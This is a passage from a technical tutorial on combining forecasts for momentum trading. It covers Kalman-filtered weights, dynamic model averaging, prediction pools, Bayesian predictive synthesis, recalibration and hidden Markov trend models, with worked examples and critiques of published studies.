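| Drift variance | Weight on momentum, period 5 | Period 6 | Period 8 | Squared error, periods 1 to 8 | Squared error, periods 5 to 8 |
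|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.737 | 0.091 | 0.222 | 12.59 | 10.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.753 | 0.056 | 0.217 | 12.94 | 10.44 |
| 0.05 | 0.816 | −0.037 | 0.226 | 14.10 | 11.64 |
| 0.25 | 1.061 | −0.188 | 0.393 | 18.29 | 15.96 |

A smaller drift variance keeps the filter closer to its old estimate, so the weight climbs less during the trend and falls less at the reversal. With no drift, the filter reduces to the regression with weights that sum to one, plus a prior centred on equal weights. That regression alone gave momentum a weight of 2.00 before period 5. The prior counts for 4 (one divided by its variance) and the data for 0.75 (the sum of squared gaps), so the filter's estimate moves only 16 percent of the way from 0.5 to 2.00. Every version still does worse than equal weights, which had a total of 8.44.

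Return forecasts are much harder to filter. Suppose the best weight for the earlier pair, whose added errors have variances of 1 and 2, drifts with a standard deviation of 0.05 a month. Once the filter settles, it closes about 0.9 percent of the gap to the true weight each month, so it needs about 80 months to halve the gap. The standard deviation of its estimate is about 0.54, so a forecaster could hardly distinguish a weight of zero from a weight of one, and the filter's path is mostly noise.

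### Dynamic model averaging

A forecaster with several predictors faces two kinds of change. The relation between an interest rate and returns may shift, and so may the set of predictors that matters. Raftery, Kárný and Ettler (2010), in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging*, deal with both by using forgetting factors. Each period has four steps:

1. For each model, divide the variance of the coefficients by a factor $\lambda$ slightly below 1. This replaces the drift variance in the Kalman filter, so the forecaster does not have to specify how much each coefficient moves.
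2. Raise each model's probability to the power $\alpha$, also slightly below 1, and rescale the results to sum to one. This pulls the probabilities towards each other.
3. Average the models' forecasts with these probabilities.
4. After the outcome, update each model's coefficients with the Kalman recursion. Multiply each model's probability by the density it gave to the outcome, and rescale.

The coefficient factor $\lambda$ gives data from $i$ periods ago a weight of $\lambda^i$, which amounts to an effective window of $1/(1-\lambda)$ periods. That is 100 periods for a factor of 0.99 and 20 for 0.95. The model factor $\alpha$ does the same to the evidence about the models. If $B_t$ is the ratio of the densities that two models gave to outcome $t$, the log odds between them after period $n$ are

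$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\alpha^{\,n-t}\log B_t.$$

With both factors at 1 the method is ordinary Bayesian model averaging, computed one observation at a time.

Forgetting limits how much evidence a model can accumulate. In the earlier example of an external predictor that overtakes momentum after a hundred periods, Bayesian averaging takes another hundred to return to equal weights. A model factor of 0.99 shortens this to 49 periods, and a factor of 0.95 shortens it to 14.

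Forgetting has a weakness when a predictor hardly moves, as an interest rate may for years. The data then add no information about its slope, but the variance of the slope estimate still grows by a factor of $1/\lambda$ each period. With $\lambda = 0.95$, fifty such periods multiply the variance by 13, and the first real move in the rate can then change the estimate sharply. One remedy is to add some prior information back at every step. Raftery and colleagues tried this on their own data and found that it made no difference.

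On the worked data, the two forecasts have no coefficients to estimate, so only the model factor matters. The table uses normal errors with a variance of 1.

| Rule | Weight on momentum, period 5 | Period 6 | Period 8 | Squared error, periods 1 to 8 | Squared error, periods 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian averaging (factor 1) | 0.755 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 13.71 | 11.22 |
| Dynamic model averaging, factor 0.9 | 0.714 | 0.014 | 0.058 | 13.03 | 10.52 |
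| Dynamic model averaging, factor 0.5 | 0.581 | 0.066 | 0.406 | 10.36 | 7.75 |
| Fixed share, share 0.1 | 0.710 | 0.058 | 0.204 | 12.41 | 9.89 |
| Equal weights | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 8.44 | 5.75 |

With a forgetting factor of 0.9, dynamic model averaging enters the reversal with almost the same weight as fixed share but recovers much more slowly. Fixed share never lets a weight fall below 0.05 here, whereas forgetting in dynamic model averaging only shrinks the log odds by a tenth each period. If momentum had missed by 7 in period 5 instead of 3.5, fixed share would have given it a weight of 0.05 in period 6, and dynamic model averaging about one billionth. A factor of 0.5 does better on this data because it keeps the weights near one half, but its effective window of two periods would make it very erratic on most real series.

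The original method has a much smaller floor. Raftery and colleagues add 0.001 divided by the number of models to each probability before rescaling. Yusupova and colleagues found this constant to be critical.

#### Steel strip and inflation

Raftery and colleagues first used dynamic model averaging to predict the thickness of strip in a steel mill. A cold rolling mill squeezes the strip to a target thickness, but its gauges measure the result only 24 samples later. They predicted the thickness from four inputs, using 19,058 samples from one strip and setting both factors to 0.99. They first averaged three models that engineers already had, then 17 models covering every combination of the inputs. The table gives mean squared errors in square microns.

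| Method | Samples 26 to 200 | Samples 201 to 19,058 |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge-meter model | 243.6 | 26.2 |
| Mass-flow model | 345.5 | 26.8 |
| Best existing model | 77.5 | 20.7 |
| Average of 3 models | 76.1 | 20.7 |
| Average of 17 models | 68.9 | 20.6 |

The average of 17 models had 11 percent less error than the best existing model in the unstable opening stretch and almost the same error afterwards. This is probably because small models predict better before there is enough data to fit the large ones. The 11 percent is rather uncertain because the opening stretch has only 175 samples and the prior variances came partly from the same strip. The more useful result is that averaging did no harm, although most of the models were poor. Results changed little for factors between 0.97 and 0.995.

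Gary Koop and Dimitris Korobilis brought the method to economics with forecasts of US inflation. Their predictors included unemployment, Treasury bill rates and three past values of inflation, according to *Dynamic Model Averaging for Practitioners in Economics and Finance* (Catania and Nonejad, 2016). Past inflation serves as momentum here. Koop and Korobilis ran the procedure with coefficient factors of 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 and 1, and forecast accuracy differed considerably between them. In quarterly data, an observation from five years ago counts for about 82 percent of the latest one at a factor of 0.99 and about 36 percent at 0.95. The results therefore depend on a factor that the forecaster has little basis for choosing in advance.

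### Choosing the forgetting factors

The simplest solution is to avoid choosing a single factor. The forecaster takes a grid of values, say 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, and treats each pair of a predictor set and a factor as a separate model. The probabilities then move towards the speeds of adaptation that have produced good forecasts. Thomas Dangl and Michael Halling applied this to stock returns, with the model factor fixed at 1. The effective factor can fall in a recession and return towards 1 in calm periods. The grid requires more computing, since ten predictors give 1,023 models and a grid of five factors raises that to 5,115.

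Adaptive forgetting instead adjusts the factor directly after each forecast error, as in Yusupova and colleagues' house price study.

A third approach, in *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection in time series* (Bernaciak and Griffin, 2022), applies discounting twice. In the first layer, the forecaster computes a separate combination for each discount factor in a grid. In the second, the forecaster scores those combinations on their discounted past performance and averages them in the same way. The forecaster still sets the factor for the second layer, but the result is less sensitive to it. The method can use losses other than log scores, so a trader could discount past trading profits. In the paper's exchange rate tests, with between 32 and 2,048 forecasts per period, the method beat its competitors. The paper uses an inflation example with only four models to illustrate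 the method's limits, which matters for anyone combining one momentum signal with a few outside predictors.

These works disagree about how much the model factor matters. Catania and Nonejad report that values of 0.98, 0.99 and 1 usually give similar results and that the coefficient factor matters more, whereas Bernaciak and Griffin found that estimating the model factor was key to performance. The results probably differ because the studies considered different ranges of values. At 0.9, a score from eleven periods before the latest counts for 31 percent as much as the latest, and at 0.7 for 2 percent, so a wide grid allows much faster adaptation than values of 0.98 and above. The model probabilities also need to adapt less when the models' coefficients already do.

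### Dynamic pools and particle filters

Dynamic model averaging scores each model separately, as Bayesian averaging does, so it also tends to favour one model over a useful mixture. Dynamic prediction pools, which Marco Del Negro, Raiden Hasegawa and Frank Schorfheide published in 2016, score the mixture itself. They extend the static pool by letting its weights follow a hidden process. With two models, an unbounded hidden number drifts over time, and a smooth function converts it into a weight between 0 and 1. The method then updates its estimate of the hidden number using the density that the weighted mixture gave to each outcome.

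Accounts of these pools' performance differ. Bernaciak and Griffin describe them as comparable to dynamic model averaging in forecasting inflation and output growth. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (Wu and Griffin, 2026) reports that they outperformed dynamic model averaging, equal weights and static pools in real time. Any advantage over dynamic model averaging was therefore probably small.

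Because the weight is a curved function of the hidden number, the Kalman formulas no longer apply exactly. The usual replacement is a particle filter, which represents the uncertain weight by many candidate values, or particles:

1. Move each particle at random, according to the assumed drift.
2. Forecast with the average of the particles' weights.
3. After the outcome, give each particle a probability proportional to the density it gave to that outcome.
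4. When a few particles hold most of the probability, draw a new set in proportion to the probabilities.

Suppose three equally likely particles put weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on momentum before period 5 of the worked data. Their combined forecasts are −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. With a noise variance of 1, the outcome of −2 changes their probabilities to 0.68, 0.25 and 0.07, and the average weight on momentum falls from 0.50 to 0.38. A real application uses a thousand particles or more.

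#### Adding the disagreement between forecasts

*Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* (Luo, Kang and Luo, 2025) adds information about the current forecasts to the drift. Each model has a hidden score, and the weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. A model's next score depends on its last score and on its diversity, which is its share of the squared disagreement among all the forecasts. The filter also estimates the strength of both effects. Because the forecasts are available before the outcome, the weights can respond to a new disagreement immediately.

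With two forecasts the diversity term does nothing, because each always has a share of one half. It helps when some forecasts are near-duplicates. If momentum forecasts 1.5 and two interest-rate models both forecast −1, the shares are 0.50 for momentum and 0.25 for each rate model. This raises momentum's score relative to the duplicates, much as grouping them would. But the term measures only how different a forecast is from the others, so a model that is usually far off also scores well. Luo and colleagues call the signal forward-looking, although it contains no information about the outcome beyond the forecasts themselves.

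A test on the real price of oil from 1992 to 2024 used the method to combine five models. One month ahead, the root mean squared error was 1.34, compared with 1.51 for the same filter without diversity, 2.24 for equal weights and 2.33 for a forecast of no change. The gain over the filter without diversity was 10 to 11 percent at one, three and six months, but in two simulations the gain was about 2 percent.

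An error 40 percent lower than with equal weights is a large gain for a combined forecast that must stay within the range of the individual forecasts, and there are reasons to doubt it. Luo and colleagues chose the filter's starting coefficients by searching for the lowest error on the oil data. In their printed algorithm, each period's forecast is also computed after the particles are reweighted with that period's outcome. If the program ran in that order, each outcome influenced its own forecast. In the Kalman example, using the weight updated after period 5 to "forecast" period 5 would cut the squared error from 9.23 to 0.83.

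### Bayesian predictive synthesis

The filters so far take the forecasts at face value, so they cannot remove a bias that all the forecasts share. Bayesian predictive synthesis treats the forecasts as data about the outcome, which may be biased, overconfident and related to each other. McAlinn and West (2017), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting*, use the regression

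$$y_t = \theta_{0t} + \sum_j \theta_{jt}\,x_{jt} + \nu_t,$$

where $x_{jt}$ is a hidden value drawn from the predictive distribution of forecaster $j$. The coefficients follow random walks with a forgetting factor. If every forecaster gave an exact number, this would be the loosest of the earlier weight regressions, with an intercept and no constraints, estimated by a Kalman filter.

The intercept, which absorbs the shared bias, can now change over time. The coefficients can correct forecasts that are always too large or too small. Because the regression estimates all the coefficients together, it accounts for forecasts that repeat each other. A wider forecaster distribution makes $x_{jt}$ less certain, and this uncertainty carries through to the combined distribution.

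The hidden values and the coefficients depend on each other, so McAlinn and West estimate them by simulation. They draw coefficients given the hidden values, then hidden values given the coefficients, and repeat this many times. The whole simulation has to run again each period.

They tested the method on US inflation from 1990 to 2014, combining four regressions on past inflation, interest rates and unemployment. The table gives mean squared errors over the 100 quarters.

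| Method | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.0598 | 0.4156 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 0.0617 | 0.4882 |
| Equal weights | 0.0575 | 0.4275 |
| Predictive synthesis, fitted one quarter ahead | 0.0512 | 0.4001 |
| Predictive synthesis, fitted four quarters ahead | – | 0.3686 |

Synthesis had 11 percent lower squared error than equal weights one quarter ahead and, when fitted to the longer horizon, 14 percent lower squared error four quarters ahead. Bayesian averaging had settled on one model before the test began. Synthesis moved weight away from that model during the 2008 financial crisis.

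The method has to be fitted at the horizon it will forecast. The version fitted to one-quarter forecasts gave distributions that were much too narrow when projected a year ahead, and its total log score was 85 points below that of equal weights. The version fitted to four-quarter forecasts scored 80 points above equal weights.

These are good results, but two choices favour the method. McAlinn and West used the final revised data, which nobody had at the time, and they tried a range of priors and forgetting factors before selecting ones that gave good accuracy. They report that nearby values did not change the main conclusions. They advise keeping the factors between 0.9 and 0.99 and testing them on an initial training period. The forecaster should raise the factor if the coefficients jump about and lower it if they barely move.

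Wu and Griffin found no comparable advantage in monthly returns on nine currencies. A synthesis of 32 models predicted the average return about as well as a combination by loss discounting, but its 90 percent intervals were wider for every currency and covered up to 96 percent of outcomes.

### Recalibrating the combined distribution

A weighted average of distributions tends to be too wide even when each one is right, because the disagreement between the models adds to its variance. Changing the weights does not fix this, but the forecaster can correct the combined distribution afterwards. Let $F_t$ be its cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of an outcome at or below a given value. If the distribution is right, the values $u_t = F_t(y_t)$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it is too wide, they cluster around one half, and if it is too high, they pile up near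 zero.

Recalibration replaces $F_t$ with $\tau(F_t)$, where $\tau$ is an increasing curve from 0 to 1. This multiplies the density at each outcome by the slope of the curve at $u_t$, so the gain in log score is the logarithm of that slope. A simple choice for $\tau$ is the cumulative distribution function of a Beta distribution. With both parameters equal to 2, it multiplies the density by 1.5 at the median and by 0.285 at the 5th percentile, which narrows the distribution.

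Wu and Griffin let the curve change over time. After each outcome, they move its parameters in the direction that would have raised the latest log score. They run five filters at different speeds, including one that keeps the parameters fixed, and combine them by dynamic model averaging with a factor of 0.95. Another version adds a neural network that adjusts the curve to the shape of the current forecast, before any error has appeared.

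In six of seven simulated settings, the filters did worse than a fixed curve re-estimated on all past data, mostly because the errors in the distribution were stable and the filters' extra flexibility fit noise. The exception was a setting in which the forecasters switched between agreeing closely and disagreeing widely. These two states needed opposite corrections, so the fixed curve made almost no correction. The network detected a switch to wide disagreement in the first period of that state, while the filters took many periods to respond.

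On the currency data, the combination by loss discounting was already close to calibrated. No recalibration method improved its log score significantly, and some made it worse. The synthesis forecasts were too wide, and recalibrating them raised the log score by up to 0.05 a month for the euro, the Swiss franc and the yen.

On US inflation, the loss-discounting combination failed most calibration tests, mainly because its forecasts were too high. Every version of recalibration corrected this, but the gains in log score were small and not significant. One filter improved a score for the 95 percent interval by about 9 percent, but a measure of the accuracy of the whole distribution improved by 2 percent at most. Recalibration is therefore worth the effort mainly for someone who sets risk limits or position sizes from the forecast distribution.

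## Feeding the predictors into the momentum model

A forecaster can use the outside predictors within the momentum model to adjust the estimated chance that the trend is about to turn, rather than weighting finished forecasts. Christensen and colleagues propose this to address late signals at reversals, which they consider the biggest cause of failure in momentum systems built on moving averages.

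### Why a moving average lags

The lag of a moving average is the average age of its observations, using the same weights. For a simple average of $p$ periods, *A bounded operator approach to technical indicators without lag* (2020) gives a lag of $(p-1)/2$ periods, or 5.5 months for a 12-month average. If a price rises by 1 every month, its 12-month average is 5.5 below it. Averages of returns also lag, as the 12-month rule did in the earlier example of a falling market.

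Twice the average minus the average of the average has zero lag while the trend is steady, but it is still wrong for a few periods after a reversal. With three-period averages, the weights from newest to oldest are 5/9, 4/9, 3/9, −2/9 and −1/9. The noise variance is 0.68 times that of a single observation, about twice the 0.33 for the simple average.

### A hidden trend that can jump

A hidden Markov model assumes that an unobserved state generates the data and that the next state depends only on the current one. In Christensen and colleagues' model, the state is the trend. It can be down, flat or up, and the return is the state's mean $\mu_k$ plus normal noise. A transition matrix holds the probabilities $a_{jk}$ of moving from state $j$ to state $k$ in one period. If $p_j$ is the current probability of state $j$, each period has two steps:

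1. **Predict.** The probability of state $k$ in the next period is $q_k = \sum_j a_{jk}p_j$, and the forecast is $\sum_k q_k\mu_k$.
2. **Update.** When the return arrives, multiply each $q_k$ by the density that state $k$ gave to the return, and rescale the results to sum to one.

Fixed share follows the same two steps, and a Kalman filter does the equivalent for a trend that moves continuously.

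Christensen and colleagues estimated the means, variances and transition probabilities mainly with the Baum–Welch algorithm. It computes the probability of each state in every period under the current parameters, re-estimates the parameters from those probabilities, and repeats until the fit stops improving. It can stop at a local optimum, so the result can depend on the starting values. Three methods of choosing the number of states gave either two or three states.

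The claim that the model does not lag because the trend can jump is too strong. Zakamulin and Giner (2022), in *Optimal Trend Following Rules in Two-State Regime-Switching Models*, show that when returns switch between two Markov states, the best trend-following rule is an exponential moving average, which lags.

Suppose returns have mean $\mu$ in an uptrend and $-\mu$ in a downtrend, with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and the trend continues each period with probability $a$. A return $r$ adds $2\mu r/\sigma^2$ to the log odds of an uptrend. The prediction step multiplies the log odds by about $2a-1$ when the odds are near even, so the log odds are approximately an exponentially weighted sum of past returns. With $a = 0.95$, the multiplier is 0.9, the same as for an exponential average with a span of 19 periods.

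When monthly returns average +1 or −1 percent and the noise has a standard deviation of 4 percent, this model needs about six months of typical returns after a reversal before its forecast changes sign. The 12-month average return would also take six months to reach zero. The model's forecast changes sign quickly only when a single return is strong evidence about the trend.

Zakamulin and Giner also consider trends that are more likely to end the longer they have lasted. The best rule then resembles moving-average convergence-divergence. On monthly S&P 500 and Dow Jones returns, this rule did better than a 10-month average or 12-month momentum, but the differences were small and not statistically significant.

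### Letting a predictor choose the transition matrix

An input-output hidden Markov model makes the transition probabilities depend on an outside variable. Bengio and Frasconi, in *An Input Output HMM Architecture*, developed it for learning to map one sequence to another. In their simplest version, the input takes a few distinct values and the model looks up a separate set of transition probabilities for each. Christensen and colleagues use this version, which requires cutting a continuous predictor into segments:

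1. Fit a spline of returns on the predictor, shifted so that its average is zero.
2. Find the roots, the points where the curve crosses zero. The curve has one sign within each segment between them.
3. Sort the past returns by the segment the predictor was in, and join the returns of each segment into one series.
4. Run Baum–Welch on each series.
5. When forecasting, look up the current segment and use its parameters in the prediction and update steps.

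The curve for the volatility ratio gave five segments and the curve for time of day gave two. The volatility curve suggested buying when recent volatility was low relative to its longer-run level (a ratio of 0.6) and selling when the ratio was 0.8. The time-of-day curve suggested buying in the early morning and selling in the afternoon.

Cutting at the roots keeps the sign of the predicted return but discards its size, so a predictor reading just past a root has the same effect as one at the curve's peak. Step 3 also places some non-consecutive returns next to each other. Christensen and colleagues consider this rare enough to ignore because the curves are smooth. The number of parameters grows quickly with the number of segments. A three-state matrix has six free probabilities, so five segments need 30.

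To illustrate one prediction step with the worked data, suppose the two states have means of 1.5 and −1.5 with a noise variance of 1, and the sign of the external predictor's forecast determines which matrix is used. The table gives the probability of an uptrend in the next period.

| Current trend | Outside forecast positive | Outside forecast negative | No predictor, or a forecast of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
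| Up | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Down | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

By the end of period 4, the probability of an uptrend is 0.999. The outside predictor forecasts −1 for period 5, so the probability of an uptrend in that period is $0.999(0.60) + 0.001(0.02) = 0.599$, and the model's forecast is $1.5(0.599) - 1.5(0.401) = 0.30$. If the outside forecast had been positive, the probability would have been 0.979 and the model's forecast 1.44. The outcome is −2, so the squared error is 5.28, compared with 11.82 if the outside forecast had been positive.

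| Rule | Forecast, period 5 | Squared error, periods 1 to 8 | Squared error, periods 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model, no predictor | 1.19 | 12.29 | 10.88 |
| Hidden Markov model with predictor | 0.30 | 6.86 | 5.83 |
| Outside predictor alone | −1.00 | 8.00 | 4.00 |
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 8.44 | 5.75 |

These totals make both hidden Markov models look better than they should, because the state means come from all eight periods and the matrices are invented. Comparing the two models is more informative. Nearly all of the predictor's gain comes from period 5. Even there the forecast stays positive, because it turns negative only if the predictor raises the chance of a reversal above about one half. A false alarm increases the error only briefly. If the outside forecast had been negative in period 3, the squared error would have risen from 0.32 to 2.90, but the outcome of 2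 would have immediately brought the probability of an uptrend back to 0.998.

A smooth function can replace the segments. Francis Diebold and co-authors and Andrew Filardo introduced the usual version in 1994, in which the probability of leaving a state is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\omega + Ax)}},$$

where $x$ is the predictor and $\omega$ and $A$ are coefficients. With $\omega = -2.2$ and $A = 1.8$, the probability is 0.02 at $x=-1$, 0.10 at 0 and 0.40 at 1, which matches the chances of a reversal in the example. This uses all the data at once and keeps the size of the predictor. Ammann, Adam and Koslik (2026), in *Non-Homogeneous Markov-Switching Generalized Additive Models for Location, Scale, and Shape*, allow a flexible curve instead and select its smoothness automatically, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose knots or cut points.

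### The 2011 futures test

Christensen and colleagues learned the model's parameters on data from the second half of 2010. They then simulated trading one S&P 500 futures contract over the 258 trading days of 2011, with 856 one-minute returns a day. They measured performance by the annualised Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation. Holding the contract throughout gave a ratio of 0.4, and trading on either outside predictor alone gave about 2.0.

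The models with a predictor in the transition matrix had Sharpe ratios more than 10 percent higher than the plain hidden Markov model fitted by Baum–Welch, but lower than either predictor alone. Trading costs cut the hidden Markov models' ratios by about 15 percent. Two other plain versions failed to beat holding the contract. One of them had estimated a negative mean for both trend states, and the market rose that year.

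One year of data is weak evidence for differences this small. The standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio over one year is about 1. Even if two strategies' returns had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference between their Sharpe ratios would be about 0.45, while the gap between the models with and without a predictor is roughly 0.2. The test also covers only one contract, and it measures trading returns, so it doesn't show whether the predictors reduced squared error.

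The combined model did worse than the predictors alone, which is a problem for the method. Christensen and colleagues attribute this to the positive covariance between the predictors and the momentum signal, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the predictor has a Sharpe ratio of 2.0 and momentum 1.7, splitting the risk equally between them gives $3.7/\sqrt{2+2\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation of their returns. This is above 2.0 unless the correlation exceeds 0.71. A plain weighted mean of the signals might therefore have beaten the more elaborate model, but they leave that comparison to future work. They also built a separate model for each predictor and only described how to use both at once. They defend the method by pointing to its returns' low correlation with the market, which could make it useful in a portfolio of strategies.

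### Later tests of predictor-driven switching

The closest later test of forecasts is *Exploring the Predictability of Cryptocurrencies via Bayesian Hidden Markov Models* (Koki, Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020), which forecasts daily returns on three cryptocurrencies from predictors including exchange rates, commodity prices, stock indices and the previous return. Some of its models use the predictors only in each state's regression, while others also use them in the transition probabilities, so comparing the two isolates the effect of adding predictors to the transitions. The table gives mean squared errors for the four-state versions.

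| Series | Predictors in regressions and transitions | Predictors in regressions only | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 28.00 | 29.43 | 31.12 |
| Ether | 24.87 | 40.55 | 53.03 |
| Ripple | 27.38 | 32.96 | 58.73 |

Putting the predictors in the transitions lowered the error in 10 of 12 comparisons, which covered two to five states and three currencies. But each error is averaged over only 30 daily forecasts, with the parameters held fixed. Koki and colleagues also use an unusual error measure, the average squared error of simulated draws from each forecast distribution. A narrower distribution therefore scores better even if its centre is no more accurate. Ether's returns had a variance of about 43 over the full sample, which would account for most of the random walk's score of 53. The large gains for Ether and Ripple may mostly reflect better estimates of volatility.

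The choice of predictors is uncertain here too. *Forecasting under model uncertainty* (Koki, Meligkotsidou and Vrontos, 2018) applies Bayesian model averaging to the choice of predictors for both the regressions and the transitions in a two-state model.

Simulations suggest that small effects on the transitions hardly matter for the next forecast. In *Multi-regime Markov-switching models with time-varying transition probabilities*, Modée, Li and colleagues (2026) generated series whose transitions depended on the last observation, an outside variable or a measure of recent fit, and fitted the correct model and incorrect ones. In 13 of 14 settings, the choice of model changed the squared error one period ahead by less than half a percent, and in the other the correct model performed worst.

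The result partly follows from the design. The largest coefficient on the outside variable was 0.20, so a one-unit change moves the probability of staying in a state only from 0.80 to 0.83. The worked example used a coefficient of 1.8. Effects this small are also hard to estimate. In the two-state case, the typical error in the estimated coefficient was 0.31 with 500 observations and 0.19 with 1,000, so a forecaster with monthly data could easily get the sign wrong.

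Modée and colleagues also fitted monthly changes in US Treasury yields from 1961 to 2024. Letting the previous yield level drive the transitions gave the best AIC at all four maturities. This is evidence only about fit to past data, and the yield level comes from the series being modelled, so it is not an external predictor.

Another design keeps the transitions unchanged and lets each predictor's slope vary with the state. *The Aligned Economic Index & The State Switching Model* (2025) reports that this design gives stronger and steadier forecasts than a regression with constant slopes, in both recessions and expansions.

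### Predictors in a Kalman trend model

A trend that moves continuously can take predictors as inputs. Let $m_t$ be the hidden expected return for the next period:

$$r_{t+1} = m_t + u_{t+1}, \qquad m_{t+1} = \phi m_t + \beta x_{t+1} + \eta_{t+1}.$$

The predictor $x$ shifts the trend directly, through one coefficient $\beta$ instead of a new transition matrix. If the estimated trend is 0.5, $\phi$ is 0.9, $\beta$ is 0.6 and the predictor is −1, the new estimate is $0.45 - 0.60 = -0.15$ before adjusting for any surprise in the latest return. The forecast can therefore turn negative before returns do. Unlike in the hidden Markov model, the predictor has the same effect whether the trend is up or down.

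The filter adds a multiple $G$ of the latest return surprise to this estimate. If $P$ is the variance of the trend estimate, $\sigma_u^2$ the variance of $u$, and $c$ the covariance of $u$ and $\eta$, then

$$G = \frac{\phi P + c}{P + \sigma_u^2}.$$

With no predictor and $c=0$, the gain converges to a constant. *Robustness of mathematical models and technical analysis strategies* (2016) shows that the filter is then a corrected exponential average of returns, so it also lags.

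A negative covariance between $u$ and $\eta$ can reverse the momentum signal. When investors begin to demand a higher return on stocks, prices fall at once, so a bad return today can mean higher expected returns later. Suppose $\phi$ is 0.95 and the standard deviations of $u$ and $\eta$ are 4 and 0.2 percent a month. If the two are uncorrelated, $G$ settles at 0.020, which is a momentum effect, but if their correlation is −0.9, it settles at −0.028, so a good return lowers the next forecast.

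Pástor and Stambaugh (2009), in *Predictive Systems*, treat the expected return as a hidden quantity that the predictors track imperfectly, so past returns add information that the predictors miss. The sign and size of that contribution depend on the correlation. They report estimates of expected returns that are substantially more precise than those from ordinary regressions on the predictors. For a momentum forecaster, this is a reason to estimate the covariance rather than assume it is zero, although the estimate will be rough with monthly data.

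Outside information can also change how fast the filter reacts. *When the Rules Change* (2026) filters a signal built from foreign investors' order flow, using a Kalman gain that adapts to market volatility. The filter improved the signal's predictive power consistently but modestly. A simple 60-period moving average had the best Sharpe ratio of the smoothing methods tested, at 0.25.

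## Choosing a method and testing the result

The choice of method depends mostly on how long a record the forecaster has and how predictable the outcome is. The table compares the main methods on these and other points.

| Method | Record needed | Number of predictors | Near-duplicates | Changing relations | Late outcomes | Output | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | None | Any, if none is very poor | Too much weight on large groups | No adjustment | No effect | Point or distribution | Negligible |
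| Estimated weights between 0 and 1 | Often hundreds of past forecasts | Two or three | Unstable split within a group | Slow | Weights lag | Point | Small |
| Bayesian model averaging | Enough to fit each model | Dozens, with a random search | Too much weight on large groups, unless the prior corrects it | Settles on one model | Weights lag | Distribution | Small to large |
| Mallows or jackknife averaging | Enough to fit each model | About a dozen, after screening | Copies of a model gain nothing | Assumes stable relations | Needs a correction for overlap | Point | Small |
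| Fixed share | Enough to tune two settings | Hundreds of experts | Needs starting weights by group | Fast | Weights lag | Point | Negligible |
| Kalman filter for the weights | Long if the outcome is noisy | A few | Unstable split within a group | Gradual | Weights lag | Point | Small |
| Dynamic model averaging | Short | About ten | As for Bayesian averaging | Gradual | Weights lag | Distribution | Moderate |
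| Predictive synthesis | Long | A few | Estimates their overlap | Gradual | Needs fitting at the forecast horizon | Distribution | Large |
| Hidden Markov model with a predictor | Long | One | Little tested | Can respond before the next return | Little tested | Distribution | Moderate |

A long record matters even more when relations change, because adapting quickly means estimating the weights from fewer observations. In the earlier pair of return forecasts, the best weights are two thirds and one third. If a break swaps them, keeping the old weights raises the squared error by about 0.33 percent. Estimating a new weight from $n$ months of data after the break raises it by about $1/n$, which takes 300 months to fall to 0.33 percent, so the outdated weights are better for 25 years. Equal weights raise the error by 0.08 percent both before and after the break, so they are the better choice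 here.

With many predictors, the choice of method also depends on how much they differ in accuracy. Weiss and colleagues cite research in which regression weights did better when a few forecasts were clearly more accurate than the rest, while weights from an eigenvector of the error matrix did better when all the forecasts were about equally good. Computing time seldom rules out a method with monthly data, but with several dozen predictors, fitting every subset takes too long and the forecaster has to draw subsets at random.

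Fast rules are harder to justify when outcomes arrive late, since a regime may end before its first losses come in. Someone who sets position sizes or risk limits needs a full distribution, which favours the Bayesian methods and prediction pools.

### Simulations with breaks and correlated predictors

Ravazzolo, van Dijk and Verbeek (2007), in *Predictive gains from forecast combinations using time varying model weights*, compared several of these methods on the same simulated data. The outcome depended on two predictors, with slopes of 0.7 and 0.3, and each of the two models used one predictor. They fitted the models on 240 observations, also used the last 60 of these to initialize the weights, and then made 120 forecasts. The table gives mean squared errors averaged over 1,000 repetitions. The regression used to estimate weights includes an intercept, and its weights need not sum to one.

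| Setting | Equal weights | Inverse-error weights | Regression weights, fixed | Regression weights, re-estimated | Kalman weights | Bayesian averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor correlation 0 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Predictor correlation 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Predictor correlation 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| One break | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1.06 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.70 |
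| Two breaks | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Two breaks, fat tails | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.53 | 1.23 | 1.15 | 1.47 |

With uncorrelated predictors, the two models forecast $1.3 + 0.7x_1$ and $1.7 + 0.3x_2$. Adding them and subtracting 2 gives the true relation, $1 + 0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2$. A regression can recover this combination, but weights that sum to one always shrink at least one of the slopes. When the predictors have a correlation of 0.9, the two models overlap so much that the choice of method hardly matters.

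The single break swapped the importance of the two predictors just as the test began. Bayesian averaging kept all its weight on the model that had done better before the break, and had more than twice the error of the Kalman weights. Re-estimating the regression each period did nearly as well as the Kalman filter after one break, but not after two. A Bayesian version of the Kalman weights came within 0.02 of the ordinary one in every setting.

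In the simulations by Ravazzolo and colleagues, the true model explains two thirds of the variance when the predictors are uncorrelated, although they describe the data as having low predictability. For monthly returns, explaining 2 percent would be good. The simulations therefore show what happens when the forecaster can estimate weights accurately within a few dozen periods, as might be possible with electricity demand.

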